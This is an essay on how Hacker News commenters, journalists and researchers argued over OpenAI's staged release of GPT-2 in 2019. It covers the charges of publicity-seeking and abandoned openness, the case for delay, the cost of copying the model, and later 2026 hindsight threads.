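# Hacker News reaction to GPT-2's staged release, February to November 2019

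## What OpenAI withheld and where Hacker News discussed it

On 14 February 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI at first published only a small version and withheld the largest because it feared misuse. It then released bigger versions in steps until November, which it came to call staged release. Users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers and startup founders, argued about the decision throughout. Some thought it was prudent, some thought it was a bid for publicity, and some thought a company named OpenAI should not keep a model to itself.

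### The model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a passage from all the previous words. The training text came to 40 GB from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI used only pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and whose links had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that determine its predictions. This was more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, had. Both are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the model weighs all the earlier words in a passage against one another before predicting the next.

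A user types an opening passage. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one of the most likely, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. No step checks facts, so the output could keep to one style and subject for a page and still describe fires burning under water, an example OpenAI itself gave.

GPT-2 impressed researchers with how many other skills it gained from learning to predict the next word. Earlier systems mostly learned a single task from data made for that task, and in GPT-2's technical paper Radford (2019) suspected that this was why they coped so badly with anything unfamiliar. Web text contains translations, summaries and questions with their answers, so a model that learns to predict it well also learns to do some of these tasks to a degree. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a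 pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7% without any training for the test. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. In translation and summarization it remained far behind specialised systems. OpenAI also admitted to hand-picking the samples in its post. It took a few tries to get a good one, and on familiar topics such as Brexit about half the attempts were reasonable.

### What OpenAI kept back

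On 14 February OpenAI released the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, the code for generating text with it, and the technical paper. It withheld the larger models' weights, the trained parameter values that let anyone who has them run and modify a model. It also withheld the training data and training code, which would have helped others build their own GPT-2.

OpenAI's stated reason was concern that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four such uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It also cited its 2018 charter, where it had written that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The explanation does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which commenters later attributed to OpenAI.

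OpenAI presented the decision tentatively, as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. "Responsible disclosure" is a computer security term for telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The term applied only loosely in February, since no particular group could fix the public's readiness to believe what it reads. It applied somewhat better in May, when OpenAI began sharing the two largest models with outside researchers who were working on defences.

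The releases ran as follows.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size as first reported | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Code for generating text, technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | A legal agreement for sharing models, a report on publication norms |
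| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

In its August post, OpenAI switched to higher parameter counts without explaining the change, so commenters who write "117M" or "345M" mean the models now listed at 124 million and 355 million.

When OpenAI released the medium model in May, it judged that model less open to misuse than the full one and thought many others could already train something similar. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or abuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November. Other organisations had released larger models by then, but OpenAI still completed the sequence, partly to give the field a finished example of a staged release. It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

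At the end of August, MIT Technology Review (2019) described a split between researchers who saw the staged release as a smart precaution and those who saw it as a publicity stunt. Hacker News commenters were split in the same way and argued about it at length.

### How Hacker News works

Y Combinator, a Californian startup investor, runs Hacker News. Anyone with an account can submit a link. Other users vote for it, and its votes and age determine its rank on the front page. Each link has a comment thread, with replies nested under the comments they answer. Users also vote comments up and down, and a comment with enough downvotes fades. Most people write under pseudonyms. The regulars include programmers, founders and some working AI researchers, so a thread there is a poor guide to public opinion. The forum was also not quite neutral, because Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator,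 was a co-chair of OpenAI. In February, one commenter posted a list of OpenAI's backers, including Altman and Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston, as useful for interpreting the company's mission statement.

A thread is good evidence of what people argued, how they worded it, and how others replied, but not of how many people agreed. Hacker News hides the scores of individual comments from other readers, most readers never comment, and one persistent person can post many of the comments. Submission scores are public but don't help much, because people upvote links they find interesting as well as ones they approve of. GPT-2 was a big story on the site, though not the year's biggest about OpenAI. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a listing of submissions about the company, shows the February announcement at 426 points, compared with 1,119 for Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI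 that July and 814 for MuseNet, a model that composes music.

Four threads carry most of the argument:

- 14 February (item 19163522), on the announcement
- 4 May (item 19830042), on the release of the 355-million model
- August (item 20771604), on a replication, in which outsiders trained an equivalent of the full model from OpenAI's published description
- 5 November (item 21454273), on the release of the full model

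OpenAI's own August release had a separate, smaller discussion titled "GPT-2: 6-Month Follow-Up", which Plushcap lists at 160 points. In an exchange about the release, the user 40four told newhaus1994 that terrorists would certainly find the technology valuable, but that it was a greater problem for a few large entities to have sole control of it. A later thread discussed OpenAI's use of human ratings to fine-tune GPT-2, which means training the finished model further to change its style. That thread drew mostly hobbyists with practical questions.

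A much later thread dates from April 2026, when the user surprisetalk submitted a February 2019 Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. Commenters there knew how things had turned out, so their remarks are evidence of hindsight, not of what anyone thought in 2019.

### The February thread

Long stretches of the announcement thread are about whether size is all that matters, not about withholding. One commenter admired GPT-2 as solid "blocking-and-tackling" work. The model's scores rose log-linearly with the number of parameters, so each doubling in size raised them by roughly the same amount. Even the largest version still underfitted its training text, so there were patterns left to learn. The commenter therefore argued that better language models needed no new architectures, training objectives or theories, just more parameters on hardware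 that was improving anyway.

Several people thought this went too far. One replied that the transformer was a recent invention, not "a vanilla RNN straight out of the 90s". (A recurrent neural network, or RNN, is an older design that reads text one word at a time.) Another wrote that nobody would be discussing this news if the field had stuck with RNNs. A third disputed the underfitting, saying that other systems came within 10% of GPT-2's Winograd score with 2 to 5% of the data, which looked more like diminishing returns. The original commenter protested that nobody had proposed to stop looking for new ideas.

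The enthusiast was right on the narrow question. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, kept nearly the same design and improved a great deal with over a hundred times more parameters than GPT-2 (175 billion, as a commenter in surprisetalk's thread recalled). But the critics had a point about credit, since the design that made scaling so effective was less than two years old when they wrote.

The argument then moved to how people learn. One commenter objected that humans don't have to read 40 GB of text to learn to write. Another guessed that they had read 4 GB in their lifetime, a tenth of GPT-2's training text. Someone calculated that, at 2,500 characters a page, 4 GB is 1.6 million pages, or 219 pages a day for twenty years. That is high, though one avid reader found it ordinary. By the same arithmetic, GPT-2's training text comes to 16 million pages, more than anyone could read. Defenders of the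 model answered that children also take in many sights and sounds before they can read. The best reply was that people who are both deaf and blind receive far less data and still reach full human reasoning.

Commenters sometimes accepted corrections from one another. One accused OpenAI of misreporting the previous Winograd record, citing a leaderboard that showed 65%, but apologised after someone pointed out that the leaderboard used a different version of the test. The same commenter worried that researchers would neglect methods that needed less computing power, and proposed a "Bicameral Order" of scientists who would each vow to use only one graphics processor for life.

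In one sample, OpenAI gave GPT-2 an opening about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote Andean valley. GPT-2 continued it as a news report that featured a fictional Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and called the unicorns "four-horned", although unicorns have one horn. Commenters found it hilarious and uncannily good. One suggested that it worked so well because it followed the structure of a standard wire story about a newly discovered species. Another said that people were already finding phrases on the web that the model had stitched together, and wanted to rename it Bumblebee, after the film robot that talks in snippets of radio. Later in the sample, Pérez says that unions between humans and unicorns seem to be common in South America, which led a commenter to wonder whether one of the 1.5 billion parameters encoded the "likelihood of mythical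 bestiality in South America".

OpenAI had also published 500 random, unselected samples, as a user of another forum, Tildes, noted in a thread titled *Better language models and their implications*. One Hacker News commenter read a batch and summarized them. In one sample, an Austin restaurant that is both vegetarian and not vegetarian struggles to open. In another, a recipe for rice and beans turns into forty steps for updating an Xbox and ends in fried soup. In a third, Soviet spectators at the Munich Olympics cheer Yuri Gagarin, who wins several medals using rockets. Other people found computer code with a link to a nonexistent wiki, and a medical abstract with a preposterous subject but consistent publication dates.

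The gap between the two sets of samples matters because readers who judged GPT-2 by the unicorns would have a quite different idea of what a spammer could do with it from those who judged it by the fried soup. At least one commenter noticed that OpenAI had reported how many tries its showcase pieces took, and inferred some curation. Others asked more practical questions about how GPT-2 compared with Google's 2018 language model BERT, whether it could answer customer-support queries, and how anyone dares to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a training run that might fail.

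One commenter asked whether anyone else was troubled by the withholding, and accused OpenAI of going back on a promise in its charter not to concentrate power. Another replied by quoting the charter's sentence about publishing less in the future.

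## The case against OpenAI: publicity and abandoned openness

Critics on Hacker News accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to get attention. They also made a separate complaint, easily confused with the first, that a company called OpenAI should not withhold the model for any reason. Both complaints drew on a phrase that OpenAI had not used.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headline writers, who soon dropped the qualifier "may be". The Guardian's headline of 14 February, which Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* reproduced, included it. A day later, Cockburn (2019) left it out of *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* in the Independent. Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described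 as Wired's interpretation. When OpenAI released the full model in November, Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* (2019) attributed the words to OpenAI itself.

OpenAI wrote that it had "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and admitted in the same post that it might be making the wrong decision. The headlines had some basis, since a company that withholds a program because people might misuse it does think release is too dangerous, at least for now. But they left out OpenAI's doubt and the fact that its decision was provisional, and they blurred the kind of danger. OpenAI was worried about spam, impersonation and fake news, while a Guardian columnist told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse". The Guardian's news story also reported that the creators were not releasing their research, although the technical paper and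 the smallest model were already public.

Hacker News commenters made fun of the staged release. One wrote in February that programs like this can't be dangerous, because "the internet is full of human like text that is mostly bullshit anyway". Somebody submitted the news under the title "OpenAI won't publish full GPT-2 (yet?) because it's too good", which earned two points, according to Plushcap. In September a commenter suggested that OpenAI might actually release the 774-million-parameter model instead of just talking about it for media exposure, although OpenAI had released it a month earlier. At least one commenter who had been amused in February had come to think by August that convincing automatic text was very disruptive and that OpenAI had decided correctly.

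### The publicity charge

On 15 February, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that language processing researchers had already reacted, mostly with hostility. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason for withholding it was to generate hype.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued this at length in an essay about the "mass hysteria" over GPT-2 (copied on Zeus News). Lipton thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work. OpenAI had applied standard tools to a new and larger dataset, and any of dozens of strong laboratories might have produced the same thing within a month or two. If so, it was hard to see what OpenAI achieved by withholding its model. Lipton also noted that the big news stories coincided with OpenAI's announcement, which suggested that the company had arranged the coverage. It had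 done this sort of thing before, when it got into the New York Times with the unsurprising finding that a system trained towards the wrong goal learns the wrong behaviour.

Lipton still found it plausible that GPT-2's fake articles had alarmed OpenAI's staff. He had considered machine-written text a real risk since 2015, when he trained a network to forge product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. A reader, Kaj, objected that OpenAI had already explained that it was withholding the model to buy a little time. Lipton replied that trying to address a question is not the same as answering it convincingly, and that a publicity stunt is a bad way to open a serious conversation.

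Another reader made a better point against him, I think it is fair to say, than Kaj did.

Bruce had published on machine learning in the 1980s and then moved to another field. He had not known that programs could now write long, coherent passages, and he suggested that specialists had lost sight of how remarkable this was.

The bluntest accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity came in the August thread, after outsiders had copied the full model for much less than one commenter had assumed OpenAI spent on it. The commenter reasoned that a government or any motivated group could have paid that much, and concluded that the drama had been "all just marketing". The next remark was that Microsoft had since invested $1 billion in OpenAI, "so I guess it worked!"

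Together with Lipton's essay, this makes a decent case against OpenAI. Withholding the model could not stop much, but it did produce coverage when OpenAI had a use for it. On 11 March, less than four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI (2019) introduced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and wrote that it would need billions of dollars for computing and for attracting and keeping talented people. Microsoft invested in July.

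The claim that "it worked" is the weak part of the publicity theory. Microsoft had an ordinary reason to invest in OpenAI, which had just set records with a language model. The theory explains the investment only if the refusal to publish impressed Microsoft more than the model did, and nobody in the thread offered evidence of that. OpenAI could also get attention without warning of danger, since its music generator MuseNet came with no such warning and scored almost twice as many points on Hacker News as GPT-2.

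Another commenter offered a self-described conspiracy theory that OpenAI talked about safety to attract researchers, since people will accept lower pay if they believe they are working for a good cause. OpenAI did recruit openly in the February post, which ended by inviting people who wanted to work on language models and their policy implications to apply for jobs.

Another commenter called AI policy a "fig-leaf" that earns companies goodwill and a say in government regulations, which then protect the companies already in the market. By that standard "the entire GPT-2 stunt was highly effective". The post gives this theory little support. In it, OpenAI asked governments to monitor the effects of AI and measure its progress, and suggested in a footnote that politicians consider penalties for misuse, but none of this would have kept a competitor out. The cynics also disagreed about the remedy.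 One wanted outside enforcement because self-regulation was only good for PR. Another thought regulation would leave governments with "weapon-grade AI hidden from the public" and wanted everyone to publish their models.

There was a duller theory too, that OpenAI's lawyers had got nervous about lawsuits.

One of the angrier commenters accused OpenAI of deliberately blurring the difference between what is possible and what is affordable. If the people who warn about AI mislead the public about the odds, the commenter asked, who will believe them later? Someone replied that the commenter should read the post before describing it, and quoted the passage where OpenAI admits that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. That passage answers the accusation that OpenAI hid how easy the model was to copy, but it doesn't show that the delay justified the attention it drew.

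The main defence of OpenAI's motives came from a commenter who worked in the field and had heard many of the arguments probably circulating inside the company. This person thought release had some chance of doing more harm than good, and saw value in practising on a mild case. Others might reject those arguments, but the commenter found them sound enough to believe that OpenAI was "acting in good faith".

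Better evidence appeared in surprisetalk's thread of April 2026, where yaroslavvb recalled training another large language model outside OpenAI at around that time, with Ben Mann. They had planned to publish the weights as a kind of "GPT-2.5", but friends at OpenAI pressed them not to. This private pressure is easier to explain as an attempt to protect OpenAI's lead than as a bid for headlines. yaroslavvb held no grudge, and thought that releasing the weights would mostly have been good for publicity anyway. In the same thread, adt quoted Connor Leahy, who had built a copy of GPT-2 and talked to OpenAI's staff about it. Leahy had found that some of them were still arguing about the policy, which would be surprising if it were a settled marketing plan.

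*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February post, comparing the decision with financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Clark was admitting to an error but not to a publicity stunt, though he would be unlikely to admit to one.

Evidence could settle several parts of the publicity charge. Journalists could say whether OpenAI briefed them in advance, and Microsoft's records might show what impressed its executives. The OpenAI staff's motives are harder to establish because they may well have been mixed, since staff could have worried about spam and also enjoyed the headlines.

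### The openness charge

The second complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. This could be true even if OpenAI was sincere in its concerns about misuse.

In February one commenter worried that a bad actor would eventually gather the same kind of data, train a similar model and share it. Another replied that OpenAI had been founded to do just that. In this commenter's account, its founders disliked a world in which only Google could afford to train on massive datasets, so they were going to be the "bad actors" who did it themselves and shared the results. The commenter asked, "isn't it supposed to be called OPENai?" and guessed that the company now wanted to keep the advantage its data gave it. Others doubted that the data was much of an advantage, since anyone could already download far more web text from the Common Crawl archive. They saw computing power as the real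 obstacle for a researcher without much money.

Two commenters brought up OpenAI's bots for Dota 2, a team-based video game. The bots had won the company a lot of publicity, but it had released neither their code nor the trained model, and one commenter complained that the public had only recordings of a few matches. The other wrote, "Surely there's no safety issues there?" and named the Allen Institute for AI and Facebook's AI laboratory as organisations that shared nearly everything. This is a good argument because the risk of misuse can't explain withholding a video game bot, so OpenAI must sometimes have kept things back for other reasons. But it doesn't show that misuse was a pretext in the case of GPT-2, where the risk was at least plausible.

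A long comment in August cited OpenAI's founding statements. In 2015 Elon Musk, a co-founder, had said the aim was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have it alone. Vishal Sikka, an early backer, had made openness a condition of his support. When other AI risk researchers criticised this approach, OpenAI argued that a small group abusing AI in secret was the more pressing threat.

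The commenter thought GPT-2 was the kind of tool those fears were about. Ten thousand people can already flood a debate without AI, but a language model would let one government or company do it on a massive scale. If OpenAI believed governments could not copy GPT-2, the commenter argued, it no longer believed in the threat it was founded to counter. If it believed only a select few should hold such tools, it had given up its reason for existing. And if it merely wanted to give people time to prepare, it should say so more clearly.

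One reply pointed out that Musk had left OpenAI, which is true but doesn't change what the founders promised. Another commenter looked up Sikka's full statement and found it ambiguous, because "openness" could mean OpenAI's freedom to work for humanity in general rather than publishing. The same person doubted that OpenAI thought governments couldn't copy the model. On the last point, OpenAI could simply cite its post, which says it wanted to give the field more time for discussion.

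The dilemma also leaves out a position OpenAI could reasonably have held, that only some tools are safer when many people have them. But this would have been a change from the company's 2015 position, and OpenAI had not explained the change.

OpenAI answered by citing its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that it would publish less on safety grounds. The August commenter called this circular, because OpenAI gave no reasons for the caveat in the charter. The commenter added that OpenAI had probably begun some of the work on GPT-2 by then, so it might have written the rule for the occasion. The dates don't really support that suspicion. OpenAI published the charter in April 2018 and the first GPT in June, so it may have had GPT in mind, but GPT-2 came later. The commenter was right that the answer is circular, though. The charter proves that OpenAI gave notice of the change ten months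 before acting on it, but a company can't show that it has kept to its founding purpose by citing its own later revision of that purpose.

The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure." EFF argued that the term implies the public will eventually get the information, but OpenAI was using it to justify withholding the full model with no date or plan for releasing it. That was accurate in February, though OpenAI eventually published the full model.

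The two charges don't fit together well. If GPT-2 was so cheap to copy that withholding it was only for show, then withholding it can't have concentrated much power in OpenAI's hands. The August commenter reconciled them by arguing that if copying the model cost an amount trivial for a government but prohibitive for a hobbyist, withholding it would keep it from the very people OpenAI had promised to empower. Both charges can therefore hold at once, but only if the price falls in that range.

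Another August commenter objected most to the combination of secrecy and profit. The commenter wrote that OpenAI had begun as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity and quickly become a for-profit "with technology so dangerous only they are allowed to wield it". The commenter would have had more respect for a company that built AI because AI is awesome, and wished OpenAI would at least change its name. The quoted description was wrong about GPT-2 within three months, because OpenAI gave the model away and never sold access to it. It fit GPT-3 better, since OpenAI sold access to that model and never published its weights.

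### The argument in 2026

surprisetalk resubmitted the Slate article on 8 April 2026, a few hours after Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that only approved organisations would get access. Commenters saw the parallel immediately. measurablefunc wondered when people would figure out "the doom marketing playbook", and salad-tycoon replied that people know about it and fall for it anyway, because the response to danger is as basic as hunger. moi2388 would also call a product too dangerous for everyone but selected corporations, if selected corporations were the customers.

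buremba proposed a rule: a model is too dangerous until a competitor releases a better one. This can at least be checked, and GPT-2 partly fits it, since larger models were available by the time OpenAI published the full version. But an honest company would behave in the same way, since there is little point in withholding something that people can get elsewhere.

OpenAI also had many defenders in surprisetalk's thread. raincole quoted its 2019 warning that the public would have to become more sceptical of what it reads online, and thought the warning had proved exactly right. johnfn found it odd that everyone had laughed at the time and that people still called OpenAI wrong in 2026, when AI-generated junk was all over the internet. SpicyLemonZest was "somewhere between frustrated and baffled" that people used GPT-2 as an example of overselling. The experts in the Slate article had disagreed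 about withholding the model but had all accepted that the risks were real. Grimblewald thought both sides had a point, because the researchers had voiced reasonable fears and the marketers had exaggerated them.

In hindsight, the defenders could point to the junk of 2026, but much more capable models produced it. It supports OpenAI's prediction about where the technology was heading, but is weaker evidence that GPT-2 itself needed to be held back. chris_va suggested that the critics' real grievance was now that OpenAI had released the model after warning of a danger, and no longer that it had exaggerated the danger.

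adi_kurian made a distinction that the headline hides. OpenAI had refused to publish GPT-2's weights, which is not the same as refusing to let anyone use a model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take them back. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access can watch for abuse and cut people off. In February 2019 the distinction made no practical difference to the public, because OpenAI offered no access to the full GPT-2 either. It matters for the comparison with 2026, when selling access had become the normal way to release a model and Anthropic was restricting even that.

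bertmuthalaly suspected that the talk of danger had been a convenient excuse for keeping the weights, and with them a commercial advantage. Zetaphor replied that companies don't need an excuse, since nothing obliges them to publish. subroutine thought GPT-2 was the last model OpenAI had released openly, and renewiltord corrected this by pointing to gpt-oss-120b. Zetaphor added that this had taken six years, and that Meta and Chinese laboratories had got there first.

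The subject came up again in June, when AbuAssar (2026) submitted *GPT-2*, a blog post about the model. minimaxir thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew how good text generation would affect society, than in 2026, when people understood the effects better and declaring Anthropic's Mythos dangerous looked like a gimmick. Somebody objected that Anthropic was a different company, and rfoo answered, "Same people." That is partly true, since Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei all signed the GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic. They may have believed in the danger all along, or they may have learned that such warnings attract publicity.

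oathvz then asked what a company could say about a dangerous model that people would accept as genuine. benterix thought it was almost impossible by now, because Sam Altman had lied too often. nullc would believe a company that deleted its models and dissolved itself. minimaxir had no objection to safety reports and limited releases, only to companies saying that they did these things because the models could be dangerous. senordevnyc couldn't see the sense in this: the companies were apparently welcome to take every precaution, as long as they didn't say why.

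## The case for holding back, and the cost of copying the model

Some commenters defended OpenAI's decision without thinking GPT-2 was very dangerous. The August commenter who vouched for OpenAI's good faith said only that the chance of net harm from release was "non-zero", and cared more about getting some practice before somebody built a clearly dangerous model. Another August commenter would have withheld even a harmless model, to help "create a culture where people think about the safety of their projects".

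Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued much the same in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He called GPT-2 a "good toy example" that researchers could use to settle their expectations before harder cases arrived. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he wrote that he would have accepted a delay of some months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. He didn't believe they would, and he thought a flat refusal to publish would move people more. Critics held the resulting attention against OpenAI, but Zelikman saw it as a good part of the reason to withhold the model.

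EFF worried that if OpenAI made secrecy respectable, other large laboratories might copy it without regard to OpenAI's reasons for it. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their data and code to themselves, and a culture of open publication pushes them the other way. EFF also complained that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of risks, not a rigorous assessment. This was a weakness in February, because others can't learn much from a trial run whose reasoning they can't see. OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in May and August.

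Some organisations followed OpenAI's example. In its August update, OpenAI said that the software company Hugging Face, and the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, had adopted similar staged releases. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". In a review of 2019, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that machine-learning researchers were often critical of OpenAI's approach, while policy people were largely positive about it, even those who thought GPT-2 was not especially risky. It also noted that the field had not agreed on firm norms by the end of the year.

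### Time to prepare, and what the patch would be

In the May thread, a commenter suggested that labs could publish their models about six months behind the state of the art. This would let people know that a technology existed before everyone could use it, and make it less likely that another team would deploy something similar while nobody else knew it was possible. The commenter expected many "angry cats" to get out of the bag in the coming decades and thought developers could at least let them out responsibly.

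Another commenter in the thread believed that OpenAI had promised to release the full model within six months, and expected something better to exist by then. OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again. If better models do arrive that quickly, a fixed delay means the public is always preparing for an outdated one. The February commenter who expected a bad actor to eventually share a copy had raised a more basic problem by asking, "Then what?", and wanted researchers to assume from the start that bad actors would eventually get hold of everything they built.

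Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2, was more sympathetic to delay. He and other specialists had warned for some time that people could misuse such models, but he said hardly anyone took this seriously until OpenAI showed what one could do. He expected that copying the model would take at least a couple of months, which left some "breathing room". He compared sudden publication to a zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw before its maker has had time to fix it, and he did not want to encourage "a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI".

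The same thinking lies behind OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". With a software flaw, secrecy lasts until the maker issues a patch, which stops the attack from working on updated machines. EFF thought the analogy failed in almost every respect. No vendor could patch this problem, so the public would have to learn about the threat to deal with it. The waiting period also had no natural end, and EFF expected the risk to grow during it as powerful institutions built their own copies and the public stayed ignorant.

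Commenters in the February thread suggested some remedies. One imagined an authority that would certify text as human-written. Another proposed a web of trust, in which people rate those they know and software uses the ratings to work out how far to trust a stranger. Somebody objected that this would trap readers in bubbles. Zelikman shared that worry and added that you don't necessarily trust everyone your friends trust.

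The obvious equivalent of a software patch is a program that detects machine-written text, but the commenter who suggested certification had already pointed out that a forger could use the detector to train a program that forges text better. OpenAI released its own detector in November, and it caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI considered this too low to rely on alone. It also expected detection to get harder as models grew, whereas a patch doesn't become less effective as computers get more powerful.

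EFF was right about the analogy, but Howard's argument doesn't depend on it. A warning is useful even when there is no cure, as long as people can act on it. EFF suggested giving academics the full model, and objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use it before the announcement but not outside researchers. OpenAI later did part of this. By August it had four research partners, who were studying, among other things, how readily people believe generated text and how terrorists might use it.

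### Burden of proof and brakes

An August commenter argued that developers have a moral duty to satisfy themselves that a model is safe before they release it. The commenter couldn't see why so many people on Hacker News thought OpenAI needed to prove GPT-2 dangerous before withholding it. Someone replied that nobody can prove a model safe or unsafe so early in the research, and that demanding proof slows the field, as regulators had slowed genetics.

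I don't think either of them could have won this argument, because while a developer withholds a model, outsiders can't collect the evidence that would settle it.

Staged release offers a partial solution, because what people do with a small model is some evidence of what they would do with the next size up. Before OpenAI released the medium model in May, it considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others might publish an equivalent, what people were already doing with the small model, and how much they wanted a larger one for good purposes. It never claimed to have proved anything, and it admitted that it was still unsure about some of these factors.

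One commenter in the May thread found all of this far too weak. They said OpenAI knew that GPT-2 would harm society, was releasing it anyway, and was fiddling with the schedule to escape the blame. They added that nobody had shown that such models were safe or would do more good than harm, and another user answered that nobody had shown the opposite. When someone said that the model was bound to be invented sooner or later and that people would just have to adapt, the commenter replied that if your car is about to roll off a cliff, you should try the brakes even if you doubt that it will stop in time. The commenter thought there might be a way to stop AI development. Training the most capable models takes a lot of trial and error on a huge amount of computing power, which is hard to do in a basement without attracting attention, so perhaps a global coalition could spot every attempt.

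One user replied, "Correction: You are in a car that doesn't have any brakes." Another made the point explicitly, arguing that whatever one company or country declines to do, somebody else will do a couple of years later. A third said that no central authority could control 7.7 billion free people, and that trying would only make it harder for some of them to learn the technology's weaknesses. A fourth asked whether the plan involved compulsory computer inspections, and claimed that many of the forum's readers could train such a model themselves but had more enjoyable things to spend the money on. The friendliest reply came from a user who recommended OpenAI as an imperfect ally and said that, judging by the ethics efforts at Facebook and Google, the industry had "bicycle brakes on a freight train".

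The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls part of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of many groups can publish something, the group that worries least about the danger decides for all of them. OpenAI's restraint could therefore last only as long as everyone else's, or until copying the model became cheap enough that somebody did it just to prove the point.

### Whom withholding stops

Critics thought OpenAI was stopping the wrong people. A February commenter pointed out that governments and rich organisations could build the full model themselves, and asked why OpenAI would not let thousands of amateurs and undergraduates use it to work on detection. Howard, who had a similar concern, thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power spending about $100,000 to escalate an existing disinformation campaign, and that the best defence would come from a large community with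 access to the same tools.

Defenders of the staged release answered that a state might misuse the model, but somebody almost certainly would misuse it if every "script kiddie" (an unskilled attacker who runs other people's programs) could have it. One cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two worldwide cyberattacks of 2017 that used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. In August, another wrote that some people will do harm for fun, "but only if it's easy".

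The two attacks are awkward examples of what script kiddies can do, because the US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. They still show that a published tool can help attackers who didn't build it, including other states. One commenter replied in February that a crowd of clumsy attackers would be useful, because amateurs, unlike skilled propagandists, get caught, and their failures would teach everyone else to put safeguards in place sooner.

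Zelikman, who sided with OpenAI, conceded that the large companies and governments with the most to gain from GPT-2 could pay for their own. If so, withholding the model could deter only those with less money or less patience, and how many people it deterred depended on how much the model cost to copy.

### The price of a copy

In March, sharemywin, in *Ask HN*, put that question to the forum. The user tree_of_item answered with an estimate from Twitter that OpenAI had used 256 of Google's TPUs, chips made for machine learning. At $8 an hour each, this came to $2,048 an hour, but the estimate's author had seen no figure for how long the training took. A follow-up on Reddit corrected the number of devices to 32 and assumed a week of training:

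32 devices × 24 hours × 7 days × $8 = $43,008

The same week with 256 devices would have cost about $344,000, so the correction made a large difference. solomatov added that OpenAI must have tried many settings before the final run, and suggested multiplying by 10 or 100, which gives between $430,000 and $4.3 million.

Howard had reached a similar figure by a different method in February. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he estimated that it would need eighty. Renting those for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with some trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. That option weakens the brakes the May commenter described, because nobody would notice eight graphics processors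 running in a spare room.

### Leahy's copy

On 6 June, according to the dates on the author page of Leahy (2019), Connor Leahy published a long essay on why he meant to release a copy of the full GPT-2. He was an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* explains how he got the computing power. Google lent TPUs to researchers, and the programme's staff usually gave Leahy more when he told them he was running short. He eventually trained the model for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

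Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. In *Addendum*, he compared the two models by perplexity. This is roughly the number of plausible options a model has for the next word at each step, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

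Leahy suspected that his model was less dangerous than even the smallest one OpenAI had released. He had mixed up his training and test texts and produced his published samples with a half-trained version. He also blamed differences in the training setup, parts of which he had to guess because OpenAI's paper left out the details. So OpenAI made copying harder by withholding its training code, at least for a student working alone.

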